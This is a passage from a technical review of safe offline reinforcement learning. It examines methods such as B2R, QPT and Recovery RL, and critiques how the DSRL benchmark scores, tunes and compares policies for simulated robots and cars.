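A solution is certain to exist if the behaviour policy stays within the budget with probability at least e^(−ε). This threshold is 37% of episodes for ε = 1 and 5% for ε = 3. The log can therefore come from a policy that ignored cost, but the planner must move further from the data if the budget is very tight.

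Lin and colleagues describe this as satisfying the constraint with probability one in theory, but acknowledge that choosing a distribution over episodes is not strictly equivalent to choosing a policy when outcomes are random. In the short-cut example with a budget of 5, the formula removes the 20 costly drives and keeps the 80 that stayed within budget. At α = 0.5, it chooses the short cut about 86% of the time. No plan contains a violation, yet about 17% of real drives would break the budget, because the planner can't control whether a drive on the short cut turns out to be costly.

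In the paper's experiments, TREBI did well against existing methods in simulation and in a large real advertising application. It seems better suited to advertising than to driving, because overspending one budget does limited damage.

### Treating the limit as a boundary

CDT treats its cost token as a target, like its reward token, even though a cost limit is a maximum. Given a cost token of 10, the policy imitates episodes with a total cost of about 10. Su and colleagues argue that such episodes are often scarce, and that some of the best behaviour may have a much lower cost.

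Their method, B2R, first removes every episode over the limit κ. It then shifts the cost tokens of the remaining episodes so that all of them start at κ:

Ĉ_t = C_t + (κ − C(τ))

With a limit of 10, B2R removes Y from the log above and raises the initial cost token from 8 to 10 for X and from 2 to 10 for Z. It leaves the reward tokens unchanged. CDT adds copies of good episodes for impossible requests, whereas B2R relabels every safe episode, so the token for a limit of 10 covers all episodes with a total cost of 10 or less. B2R also changes the transformer to encode the order of steps by the distance between them instead of their absolute position.

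On the driving task where giving CDT a lower cost target barely helped, B2R's normalised cost was 0.63. Across the benchmark, B2R's cost, averaged over three limits, stayed within the limit on 35 of 38 tasks. Removing the relabelling raised cost on nearly all of the nine tasks tested. Shifting all tokens by the same amount worked best overall, but three other ways of aligning them also worked better than no alignment.

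Filtering out unsafe episodes discards whatever a policy could have learned from them, and a tighter limit leaves fewer episodes to train on. When Su and colleagues kept only 5% of the safe episodes, normalised cost was about 2.4 and 2.5 on two tasks where the policy had been safe with all of them. With 20%, both were safe again. Results on the driving task were erratic, with a cost of 0.33 with 5% of the data, 2.57 with 20% and 0.09 with 50%, although Su and colleagues describe the decline with less data as graceful.

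The paper's safety theorem offers little reassurance. It says that

P(cost ≤ κ) ≥ 1 − exp( −(δ − σH)² / (2H · C_max²) )

where σ is the average error in predicting one step's cost, C_max is the largest cost of a step, and the policy plans to spend at most κ − δ/2. A plan can't cost less than zero, so for κ = 10 the margin δ is at most 20. With 1,000 steps, C_max = 1 and almost perfect predictions, the theorem guarantees only an 18% chance of staying within the limit. The proof also has a gap, because its steps cap the cost at κ + δ/2, or 20 in this case, instead of κ.

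B2R's main version trains each model for a single cost limit κ, so the limit can't be changed without retraining. An extension relabels the dataset for each of the limits 10, 20 and 40 and trains one model on all three versions. On three tasks, this model met the limit in eight of nine cases and performed about as well as separate models. The tests used the same three limits as training, so they don't measure how the model behaves at other limits, such as 15.

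### Adding critics to the transformer

A critic avoids the problem with lucky episodes because it averages over outcomes. In the short-cut example, a cost critic trained on all 100 short-cut drives would estimate a cost of 10 (ignoring the discount), so a policy with a limit of 5 would not take the short cut.

The Q-learning Penalized Transformer (QPT) of Hu and colleagues combines this with CDT's tokens and relabelling. Its critics guide training and also help choose actions when the policy runs. The transformer proposes 50 actions, each for a slightly different requested reward but the same remaining cost. QPT discards the actions whose Q_c exceeds the remaining cost and takes the one with the highest Q_r from the rest. The user also doesn't have to find a suitable reward request by trial and error.

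The researchers tested each part on Hopper, with a limit on its velocity.

| Version | Reward | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation with relabelling | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Reward critic added in training | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Cost critic added in training | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Both critics added in training | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Both critics in training and action selection | 0.88 | 0.45 |

Using both critics improves reward and cost, whereas using either alone pushes the policy too far in one direction. QPT stayed within a cost limit of 10 on all 38 DSRL tasks, although the researchers used measured reward and cost to choose which configuration of each method to report.

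Without retraining, QPT and CDT both earned more reward when given looser cost limits. On two button-pressing tasks, CDT earned more than QPT but exceeded the limit, while QPT stayed within it. The researchers adjusted the requested reward for each limit, so someone still has to choose a sensible reward to request.

The selection rule could work poorly at other limits for two reasons. QPT's cost critic takes only the state and the action, but the policy's later behaviour also depends on the limit. If the policy would go on to incur a cost of 4 under a tight limit and 36 under a loose one, a single estimate can't be right for both. The rule also compares a discounted estimate with an undiscounted budget, so an action whose cost is spread over a long episode can pass even if the total far exceeds the remaining budget.

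### Adjustable limits with value-based methods

Other methods rely on critics and adapt them to a changing limit. BCORLE(λ), which Lin and colleagues discuss, adds the Lagrange multiplier to the state of a BCQ policy. The user can then vary the weight on cost, but has to know which weight leads to the desired total cost. Lin and colleagues warn that adding such information to the state enlarges the dataset and increases the computation needed for training.

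Constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS), which Chemingui and colleagues published in 2025, wraps a Q-learning method to enforce the cost limit. A simple switching rule could choose the policy with the highest estimated future reward among those whose estimated future cost is within what remains of the limit. If three policies have estimated rewards of 30, 45 and 60 and costs of 2, 5 and 14, the rule picks the second policy with 6 left and the third with 20 left. Switching requires no retraining, but the quality of the choice depends on the accuracy of the estimates. In tests by Hu and colleagues, CAPS met a limit of 10 on 25 of 38 tasks. Results at a single limit are little evidence of how well it adapts to others.

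A third approach is the constraint-conditioned actor-critic of Guo and colleagues (2025). Hu and colleagues class it with methods that construct or augment data to keep policies away from unfamiliar actions. Avoiding such actions addresses the main risk of using critics in this setting.

### Whether critics bring extrapolation error back

Pure imitation has no Bellman backup, so a wrong estimate for an unfamiliar action can't spread to earlier states, and no optimiser favours actions whose costs are underestimated. QPT reintroduces both risks. Its backups use the critic's value for the policy's own action, its training moves the policy towards actions with favourable estimates, and its selection rule picks among 50 candidates. Its cost backup also uses the lower of two estimates, which is less cautious than using the higher one.

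The design limits the damage from critic errors by using up to nine steps of logged cost in its backups before relying on an estimate, and by drawing every candidate from a network that imitates the log. On one driving task, normalised cost stayed between 0.80 and 0.90, with no clear trend, as the number of candidates increased from 1 to 100. Hu and colleagues still caution that more candidates make the choice more vulnerable to biased critics. On Hopper, reward rose as the weight on the reward critic increased to 1, but fell sharply at 2. Critic errors may have overwhelmed the imitation term, though Hu and colleagues don't compare the critics' estimates with real returns.

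The theory doesn't settle the question. Hu and colleagues state that the critics improve on the bound for imitation, but they assume that the critics make better actions more likely, which is the point in doubt. The cost part of the proof also has a sign error, because it multiplies a positive number by a non-negative cost and obtains a negative bound.

Switching among a few complete policies makes this kind of error less likely. In the earlier example of ten unsafe actions, at least one looked safe 95% of the time. With three options, the figure would be 58%, which is still far too high to rely on. A small set may also lack the best policy for a new limit.

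## The DSRL benchmark and what its results show

Most of the results so far come from one benchmark, DSRL. How far to trust them depends on where the data came from, how Liu and colleagues scored the policies, and how they chose each method's settings.

### Where the logs came from

The release has three software packages. FSRL trains policies online to generate data, DSRL holds the resulting logs, and OSRL contains baseline methods that learn from them. For the robot tasks, Liu and colleagues trained several safe-learning algorithms while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, and recorded the episodes. They also kept the policies' actions fairly random so that training could adapt to each new limit. Each log therefore contains behaviour ranging from cautious to reckless. The driving logs come from a rule-based driver model instead.

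They then plotted every episode by its total reward and total cost and removed some wherever many similar ones clustered, leaving just over 75,000 episodes.

| Simulator | Tasks | Episodes | Longest episode | Cost limits tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, navigation | 16 | 40,310 | 1,000 steps | 20, 40, 80 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, speed limits | 5 | 11,399 | 1,000 steps | 20, 40, 80 |
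| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | 14,498 | 500 steps | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 9,000 | 1,000 steps | 10, 20, 40 |

Thinning makes the log more varied, but it can distort how often costly episodes occur. Suppose a policy runs 1,000 times in a random environment, and 950 episodes have no cost while 50 have a cost of 40. The policy's average cost is 2. If the filter keeps 50 episodes of each kind, the average in the log is 20, and a critic trained on that log learns the wrong probabilities. This problem doesn't arise in a deterministic task, because an action leads to the same result however many copies of it the log contains.

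The unsafe episodes are also unlike most real accidents. They come from agents that pursued reward under a loose limit, or from a driver model set to be aggressive, so violations are plentiful and often come with high reward. A factory's log might contain only a handful of violations, caused by a worn part or a distracted operator. DSRL therefore gives a cost critic far more examples of harm than other datasets would be likely to provide. Some methods did badly in PROCO's experiments, which removed the unsafe data from these same logs.

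### How the scores work

For a policy with an undiscounted total reward R and total cost C per episode, the DSRL package computes two scores:

normalised reward = (R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

normalised cost = C / l

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest total rewards recorded for the task. If the cost limit l is zero, the second formula adds a small constant to both the numerator and the denominator. For example, if the recorded rewards run from 100 to 500 and a policy earns 340 at a cost of 15 under a limit of 20, its normalised reward is 0.6 and its normalised cost is 0.75.

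The episode that sets r_max may have broken every limit, so a safe policy often can't reach a normalized reward of 1. A policy that earns less reward than the lowest-reward logged episode gets a negative score.

Liu and colleagues tested each method at three cost limits, with three training runs per limit and 20 episodes per run, and averaged the 180 results.

### Seven baselines

Two of the baselines use plain imitation, BC-All on the whole log and BC-Safe only on the episodes within the cost limit. The other five are the constrained decision transformer (CDT), constraints penalized Q-learning (CPQ), BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and COptiDICE, all described in earlier sections. Each pair in the table gives average reward, then average normalised cost. The second column counts the tasks on which a method's normalised cost was below 1.

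| Method | Safe tasks (of 38) | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 7 | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
| BC-Safe | 31 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CDT | 21 | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 8 | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lag | 14 | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| CPQ | 20 | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
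| COptiDICE | 8 | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 |

BC-Safe is the only method with an average cost below 1 in all three simulators, and it has no critic and no multiplier. However, it earns less reward, especially in driving, where it earned less than half as much as BC-All. These results only partly support the argument that deleting unsafe episodes throws away too much. Deleting them did lower reward, but the methods that kept them mostly failed to stay safe.

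CPQ was unsafe on some tasks and earned very little reward on others. On a task where a simulated car presses buttons among obstacles, its normalised cost was 12.51. On the nine driving tasks, its cost was close to zero, but its average reward was lower than that of the worst logged drive. Those nine tasks make up almost half of the 20 on which CPQ was safe, and another of the 20 is a walking task on which its reward was −1.01. Counting safe tasks without looking at reward therefore makes a policy that barely moves look better than it is.

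Liu and colleagues attribute such swings to errors in the cost critic, which fits the earlier sections on critics and multipliers. This explanation is still an inference, because the results don't compare the critics' estimates with the measured costs.

CDT earned more reward than BC-Safe on most tasks but exceeded the cost limit on all eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks that involve reaching goals or pressing buttons. Chance plays a large part in these tasks, and this kind of luck misleads CDT. When an episode begins with a clear path to the goal, the robot collects a high reward at zero cost without any special skill.

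### Thin, tempting and mislabelled logs

Real logs are rarely as varied as the DSRL datasets, so Liu and colleagues also trained the baselines on deliberately degraded versions of the Bullet and Safety-Gymnasium data.

Reducing the number of episodes raised the constraint cost of most methods. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were noticeably sensitive, while CDT was little affected. This somewhat supports the view that critics need broad data coverage more than imitation does.

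They also removed episodes from selected regions of the reward–cost plot. Removing the higher-reward half of the low-cost region leaves a *tempting* dataset, like those used to test OASIS. Policies trained on it usually had high reward and high cost in the Bullet tasks. Removing the higher-reward half of the high-cost region instead tended to make policies safer.

A third kind of damage creates false "lucky" episodes. The filter selects up to 10% of the high-cost episodes and rewrites their records to show high reward and low cost. With this data, CPQ earned much less reward and incurred more cost in Safety-Gymnasium. Methods that rely on a safety label, such as BC-Safe, are also vulnerable. If a log has 1,000 safe and 1,000 high-cost episodes and the filter relabels 10% of the latter, BC-Safe trains on 1,100 episodes, of which 100 are unsafe. Because these episodes are mislabelled, the test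 is closer to the poisoning experiments in *Safe-RULE* than to the ordinary role of chance in an environment.

### What an average below 1 can hide

Averaging over three cost limits is lenient. A method with normalised costs of 0.2, 0.2 and 2.4 averages 0.93 and counts as safe, although it far exceeded one limit.

BC-All shows that this happens in practice. It ignores the limit, so one can work backwards from its score to its actual cost. In Safety-Gymnasium, a constant cost C gives an average of

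C × (1/20 + 1/40 + 1/80) / 3 ≈ 0.029 × C

On one of the goal tasks, BC-All scored 0.95, which counts as safe in the benchmark but implies a cost of about 33 per episode. That is within the limits of 40 and 80 but far above the limit of 20. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) trained the same baseline on the same task and measured a cost of about 37, so the estimate seems sound.

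Averaging over tasks has a similar effect. BC-Safe's average of 0.58 in driving includes one task at 3.25, and its average of 0.75 in Safety-Gymnasium includes one at 3.38.

Single episodes can be much worse than any of these figures. On a task where a four-legged robot moves in a circle, BC-Safe had an average cost of 0.96 with a standard deviation of 2.67 over the 180 episodes. Because costs can't be negative, a spread that wide means at least one episode had a normalised cost above 8. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, which introduced FOCAL, cautions that the benchmark measures average episode cost rather than safety in every state.

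Results also depend on the simulator. Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym both have tasks where a car drives in a circle, with almost identical definitions. BC-Safe, CDT and CPQ all met the limit in the Bullet version, with costs of 0.84, 0.95 and 0.33. All three failed in the two Safety-Gymnasium versions, with costs between 1.38 and 3.38. Liu and colleagues suggest that the Safety-Gymnasium tasks are harder because they have more steps, each covering less time. Tighter limits can't explain the failures, since the Safety-Gymnasium limits allow slightly more cost per step. If a difference in time steps can change whether three methods meet the limit, a safe score in one simulator is weak evidence that a method would be safe on a real machine.

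### Choosing settings without a simulator

Liu and colleagues tuned the baselines by running the trained policies in the environment. They first switched off the cost limit and adjusted general settings until the base algorithms solved the task. They then set the limit to 40 and searched over the safety settings, followed by the settings particular to each method. This is reasonable for a benchmark meant to measure the methods at their best, but someone with only logged data cannot tune this way and should expect worse results.

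Selection also makes the scores themselves look better than they should. Suppose a setting has a true normalised cost of 1.1, and its measured average varies around that value with a standard deviation of 0.2. It will look safe about 31% of the time. A researcher who tries ten such settings, with independent errors, has more than a 97% chance of finding at least one that looks safe.

Hu and colleagues reported the configuration with the highest reward among those with a measured cost below 1. This rule favours configurations just below the limit, and their own method, QPT, has a cost of 0.90 or more on 13 of its 38 tasks.

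*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) tries to choose settings from historical data alone. It studies bus holding, which means delaying buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced. The researchers trained policies with different settings and scored each by its critic's average value at the end of training. They then ran each policy in 100 simulated episodes, and the first four in the comparison kept the buses more evenly spaced than a method trained online did.

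That is encouraging for reward, but the same rule would be risky for cost, because it would favour policies whose critics underestimate it.

Haroon and Fleming give each logged episode a safety score, learned from comparisons between short clips, and train a policy to copy the episodes that score above a threshold. They don't estimate the policy's cost. The threshold is the only setting to choose. To set it, a person checks whether each of 200 randomly drawn episodes went over the cost limit. The researchers then use a statistical test to look for a threshold at which, with 90% confidence, no more than a quarter of the selected episodes are unsafe.

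Suppose the log has 2,000 episodes and the strictest threshold selects the top 300. About 30 of the 200 checked episodes will be among them. If 3 of those 30 are unsafe, the test accepts the threshold, because a selection that was more than a quarter unsafe would produce so few only about 3% of the time. If 6 are unsafe, the test rejects the threshold, because such a selection would produce 6 or fewer about a third of the time. The method then falls back on a cautious selection, which it marks as uncertified. It certified a selection on only four of 15 tasks. The guarantee covers only the training data, so a policy that copies mostly safe episodes can still act unsafely. Haroon and Fleming report the policy's cost but don't guarantee a bound on it.

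A simpler precaution is to prefer methods that need little tuning, such as FISOR. When Zheng and colleagues varied two of its settings on a pushing task, the policy became more aggressive or more conservative, but its safety changed little. In the same paper, methods with an adjustable cost limit were less predictable. A lower limit sometimes led to a higher final cost, so users can't rely on lowering it to gain a safety margin.

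### Which scores are comparable

Papers that report results on DSRL often use different limits and tasks. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced LSPC, averages results over the original three limits and copies its baseline figures from Liu and colleagues. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), whose method PreSA learns from feedback instead of recorded rewards and costs, also tests at three limits. Other papers set their own limits.

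| Limit in Safety-Gymnasium | Limit in Bullet and MetaDrive | Tasks | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| average over 20, 40, 80 | average over 10, 20, 40 | 38 | Liu and colleagues; Su and colleagues |
| 10 | 10 | 38 | Hu and colleagues |
| 10 | 5 | 26 | Zheng and colleagues; the FOCAL paper |
| not tested | 5 (Bullet only) | 8 | *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* |
| 20 for speed, 25 for navigation | not in the main test | 15 | Haroon and Fleming |

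A policy with a cost of 15 in a navigation task would score 0.44 under the original protocol, 0.6 under that of Haroon and Fleming, and 1.5 under that of Zheng and colleagues. The same policy would therefore pass the first two tests and fail the third.

Plain behaviour cloning ignores the cost limits, so it gives a rough check on how much the limits alone explain. On the eight Bullet tasks, its average cost was 3.36 in the original benchmark. Changing the limit to 5 should raise that to 11.5, and Zheng and colleagues report 10.58. In MetaDrive, the same calculation gives 7.1, but they report 3.21, so something besides the limit must differ there.

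Results for the same baselines also vary a great deal between papers. All three comparisons below cover the same nine driving tasks, and each pair of numbers gives reward, then normalised cost.

| Method | Liu and colleagues (10, 20, 40) | Zheng and colleagues (5) | Hu and colleagues (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.42 / 0.80 | 0.25 / 1.45 | 0.42 / 0.57 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.54 / 2.05 | 0.59 / 7.48 | 0.29 / 0.64 |
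| COptiDICE | 0.58 / 2.77 | 0.63 / 10.26 | 0.07 / 0.93 |
| CPQ | −0.06 / 0.06 | −0.06 / 0.24 | −0.05 / 0.10 |

COptiDICE appears unsafe in two papers and overly conservative in the third. The most likely reason is that Hu and colleagues chose configurations by their measured cost, which pushes a method with an unreliable multiplier towards very cautious settings. Comparing a new method with baseline results copied from another paper therefore also means comparing two approaches to tuning.

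Copying results from other papers can mix protocols within a single table. Hu and colleagues state that they ran the baselines themselves with a limit of 10, but their figures for BCQ-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE on the four button tasks match those of Liu and colleagues in every printed digit, including CPQ's 12.51. Liu and colleagues' figures are averages over limits of 20, 40 and 80, so they don't belong in a comparison at 10. Kim and colleagues also reuse figures in their stricter comparison, but they disclose that the TREBI and FISOR results come from Zheng and colleagues.

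The choice of tasks matters as much as the limit. Zheng and colleagues found FISOR safe on 26 tasks, but these include only nine of the 21 in Safety-Gymnasium. Hu and colleagues tested it on all 21, and it failed on five of the 12 added tasks, with a normalised cost as high as 12.8. FISOR's average cost in Safety-Gymnasium was 0.35 on the original nine tasks and 2.01 on all 21.

### The best results, and the baseline they have to beat

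No method scores best under every protocol. QPT has the strongest record at a limit of 10. B2R was safe on 35 tasks under the original three-limit average, compared with 31 for BC-Safe. FISOR and FOCAL have the strongest records under the stricter limits of Zheng and colleagues.

QPT's lead is smaller than it looks once BC-Safe is beside it.

| Method | Safe tasks (of 38) | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
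|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPT | 38 | 0.42 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.84 |
| BC-Safe | 37 | 0.36 / 0.74 | 0.58 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.13 |

BC-Safe failed on only one task, and its figure there (3.38) again matches the one from the original benchmark, so it may not reflect a limit of 10 either. QPT's improvement over BC-Safe is modest for a method that uses a transformer and four critics. It earned nearly twice as much reward in driving but at most 0.06 more in the other two simulators, and on four tasks BC-Safe earned more reward while staying safe.

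The PreSA paper reports a similar result in Safety-Gymnasium, where PreSA clearly beat two of the three baselines that were trained on recorded rewards and costs, but not the third, BC-Safe. The comparisons for FISOR and FOCAL omit BC-Safe, so we can't tell how much of their success simple filtering would have matched. Kim and colleagues included a version of BC-Safe that uses a diffusion model. BC-Safe should have more difficulty when the cost limit is very low, because fewer logged episodes qualify for copying.

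Haroon and Fleming's experiments are the closest thing to an independent check. They retrained several baselines on 15 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs for their main results. BC-Safe stayed within the limit on 12 of the tasks. The three it failed included a swimming robot task and one of the button tasks, both of which it had also failed in the original benchmark. CDT broke the limit on all eight goal and button tasks, as it had before, even when given a cost target of one fifth of the limit. These main contrasts therefore seem robust, despite any problems with individual scores.

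CDT then became safe when Haroon and Fleming trained it only on their certified selection of episodes. Its architecture was the same, so its earlier unsafe behavior came largely from the data it was imitating.

Another of their results bears on stitching. When they copied safe segments instead of whole safe episodes, the policy was safe on only two of the 15 tasks. A segment with no cost may lead up to a crash, as with the car that holds its speed towards the lorry, and the policy learns to do the same. They also tried weighting individual actions by the true recorded cost, and the running robot HalfCheetah had a cost of 235 against a limit of 20. They argue that safety depends on manoeuvres that last many steps, and that weighting single steps breaks these up. On one goal task, however, five of 11 such configurations met the limit. Methods like FISOR also weight single actions, but by the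 worst future violation, which takes the rest of the manoeuvre into account.

### Evidence from outside the simulator

All of these scores come from simulated robots and cars, and Liu and colleagues call for tests with real data. Apart from the advertising system that Lin and colleagues tested, there is little field evidence. DeepThermal, which Zhan, Xu and colleagues described in 2022, uses offline reinforcement learning to control combustion in thermal power stations, and some of its developers also created CPQ. Zheng and colleagues cite DeepThermal to support their view that safe offline learning is practical for industry, but they don't say which quantities it constrained or how often the plants went outside their limits. Those details matter because a controller could burn fuel more efficiently and still break an operating limit more often.

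*DexDICE*, by Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), tests its method on a physical mobile robot, which learned to navigate from demonstrations that people gave by remote control. One set was safe but not necessarily efficient, and another was efficient but sometimes unsafe. The method imitates the efficient set as closely as it can while using only actions that the safe set covers. It doesn't have to match how often the safe demonstrators took each action. The overtaking example in the first section showed the same difference between staying within the actions in a dataset and matching their frequency.

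Seo and colleagues report that the robot performed substantially better with their method than with competing ones, and that the method worked well with scarce or poor data. They also prove that an ideal solution would, with high probability, never enter an unsafe region. In practice, a classifier has to estimate which actions the safe set covers, and the guarantee does not account for its errors.

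The robot learned without any recorded costs, but people had to sort the demonstrations into safe and efficient ones beforehand. The experiment therefore supports careful imitation on real hardware, but it does not show how a cost critic trained on real accidents would perform.

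## Risk critics trained on logged violations and used for online recovery

At least one risk critic trained on real collisions has run on a physical robot. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) deliberately steered a surgical robot into obstacles and trained a critic on the recordings. They then let the robot learn a task by trial and error, using the critic to screen its actions.

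Recovery RL uses two policies. The *task policy* maximises reward and ignores violations. The *recovery policy* lowers risk and takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. FISOR instead learns both kinds of behaviour offline in one network.

### A log of staged collisions

To collect violations for the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at random positions and drove it toward the nearest obstacle. For tasks where a gripper must lift one block without toppling others, a simple controller moved the gripper toward the block and added random noise once it was close. The log doesn't have to include completed tasks. Each row records the state, the action, the next state and a label c, which is 1 if the state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise.

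The risk critic learns from this backup:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[ Q_risk(s′, a′) ]

The factor 1 − c ends the sum at the first violation, which also ends the episode, so the total never exceeds 1, whereas an ordinary cost backup would keep adding costs after a crash. With γ_risk = 1, the estimate is the probability of any future violation, and a smaller γ_risk gives distant violations less weight. The next action a′ comes from the two policies combined, so the estimate covers the system that will act, including its recoveries. Thananjeyan and colleagues train two copies of the critic and use the higher estimate.

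The recovery policy was either model-free or model-based. The model-free version is a network trained to output the action with the lowest Q_risk. The model-based version uses a learned dynamics model to predict the results of short action sequences and picks the sequence with the lowest total Q_risk.

### One hand-over in numbers

In the example from the section on feasibility, a car approaches a stationary lorry at 15 metres per second and can slow by 5 metres per second every second. The task policy always proposes to hold speed. Doing so at 35 metres takes the car to 20 metres, where even full braking leads to a collision three steps later. With γ_risk = 0.8, braking at 20 metres has a risk of 0.8³ = 0.51, so the backup for holding speed at 35 metres gives 0 + 0.8 × 0.51 = 0.41.

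The table assumes an accurate critic and uses the settings from two of the navigation tasks in *Recovery RL*.

| Gap | Risk of holding speed, γ_risk = 0.8 | Threshold 0.3 | Risk of holding speed, γ_risk = 0.65 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0 | task policy acts | 0 | task policy acts |
| 35 m | 0.41 | recovery policy brakes, car stops in time | 0.18 | task policy acts |
| 20 m | 0.64 | recovery policy brakes, too late | 0.42 | recovery policy brakes, too late |

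With the second pair of settings, the car crashes even though the critic makes no mistake, because the system reacts only three steps ahead and this car needs four. The discount and the threshold together set how far ahead the system reacts. A violation that is certain to occur in k steps has a risk of γ_risk^k, so with the first pair the system reacts up to five steps ahead.

With a larger γ_risk, the critic would react earlier, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that raising it too far spreads high risk over most states and actions, so the critic barely distinguishes safe from unsafe. The discount also lowers the estimated risk of immediate dangers. An action with a 35% chance of a collision at the next step has a risk of 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28, which is below a threshold of 0.3, so the action is allowed.

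### Which action goes into the training data

After a hand-over, the executed action differs from the one the task policy proposed. The risk critic and recovery policy train on the executed action, but Thananjeyan and colleagues relabel the task policy's data with the proposed action. In the example, the task policy would train as if holding speed at 35 metres had caused the car to slow down.

The relabelled data are physically inaccurate, but they correctly describe how the task policy's environment responds to its proposals. In that environment, proposing to hold speed at 35 metres makes the car brake. Without relabelling, the task policy never learns what its proposals lead to and may keep repeating them. In an ablation on the block-lifting task, the robot rarely succeeded without relabelling. The task policy also learns from the relabelled data that a dangerous proposal is harmless, so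 removing the recovery policy after training would be unwise.

*SafeExplorer* (2026) treats relabelling as acceptable for off-policy Q-learning, which Recovery RL uses, but finds that it biases on-policy methods, which assume that the data come from the current policy's own actions. Frequent hand-overs to a safety policy can also cause problems for off-policy methods. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), a previously trained safety policy guards a new task policy that starts out acting at random, so most of the early data come from the safety policy. This mismatch can make the task critic overestimate reward. According to the paper, taking the minimum over separately initialised critics should prevent this, because the critics tend to disagree about unvisited states.

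### Results in simulation and on a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks: three navigation tasks in two dimensions, two block-lifting tasks, and a maze that the agent sees only through camera images. They compared it with an unconstrained learner and five earlier safe methods, including SQRL, which Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning to be Safe*. Four of the five safe methods used the same pretrained risk critic as Recovery RL, but used it to train a single policy for both reward and safety.

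The main measure was the number of successes divided by the number of violations during online training, with 1 added to each. In simulation, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. In the block-lifting tasks, this held only for model-based recovery, and the model-free version did much worse.

The ratio exaggerates small differences when violations are rare. A method with 99 successes and no violations has a ratio of 100, and a single violation halves it. The separate counts of successes and violations are more informative, and they also favour Recovery RL in most tasks. With a moving obstacle, though, Recovery RL succeeded less often than the best alternative.

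On the physical robot, a da Vinci Research Kit, the task was to move the tip of an arm to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. Recovery RL's ratio was about three times that of the next best method. Each method was run three times. The comparison included only the unconstrained learner and a plain Lagrangian method, so it doesn't show how the stronger baselines would have performed on hardware.

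These counts exclude the violations in the log. *SafeExplorer* notes that offline training adds no new falls, but the falls in the dataset still happened. For the surgical robot, 649 of the 6,000 logged steps were violations. Staged collisions at a controlled speed presumably do less damage than accidental ones, which is the argument for collecting them.

### What the logged violations contributed

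The most relevant experiment removes parts of the method on the block-lifting task. Performance dropped sharply without offline pretraining of the critic and recovery policy. It dropped much less when both were pretrained but not updated afterward. Most of the benefit on this task therefore came from pretraining on the logged data.

The log could also be much smaller than the standard one, which had 20,000 steps, including 363 violations. A log of 1,000 steps worked well too, and performance fell substantially only below that. If the smaller log had the same proportion of violations, it contained about 18. This is encouraging for anyone with few recorded accidents, but it comes from a single task, and the gripper in the log had approached the same block that the task policy later tried to lift. A log from elsewhere in the workspace would probably have helped less.

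Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened.

| Task | Logged steps | Violating steps in the log | Recovery already active, model-free | Recovery already active, model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% | 86% |
| Block lifting | 20,000 | 363 | 95% | 98% |
| Block lifting, moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 55% | 27% |
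| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% | not run |

In nearly all violations during ordinary block lifting, the critic detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to escape it. The paper counts a late warning as a failure of recovery, so the critic may have caused some of these failures. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic could call a human supervisor where recovery is hard to learn. That seems reasonable for block lifting, but it would not have prevented any violations on the surgical robot, because the critic rated the proposed action as safe each time one occurred. In the only hardware test, therefore, the critic was the weak part, at least with camera images and 6,000 steps of data.

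### A critic fitted to other drivers

Suppose every logged driver held their speed until they hit the lorry, and the critic has learned the risk of that behaviour. At 65 metres, the collision is five steps away, so the estimated risk is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 and the recovery policy takes over. But the car could have held its speed for two more seconds and still stopped. A system like this brakes far too early, and in a narrow space it might never reach its goal.

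Online updates can correct this, because the logged rows stay in the training data while a′ changes with the current policies. Once the recovery policy has braked safely a few times, the critic's risk estimate for braking is low. The target for the old row in which a driver went from 65 to 50 metres then becomes 0.8 times the estimated risk of braking at 50 metres, which is close to zero.

The correction depends on the critic generalising about braking, because the hand-over prevents the car from trying the blocked action. The critic gets more direct feedback on missed dangers, because each one ends in a violation that enters the data. If the critic generalises poorly, needless hand-overs can therefore last longer than missed dangers.

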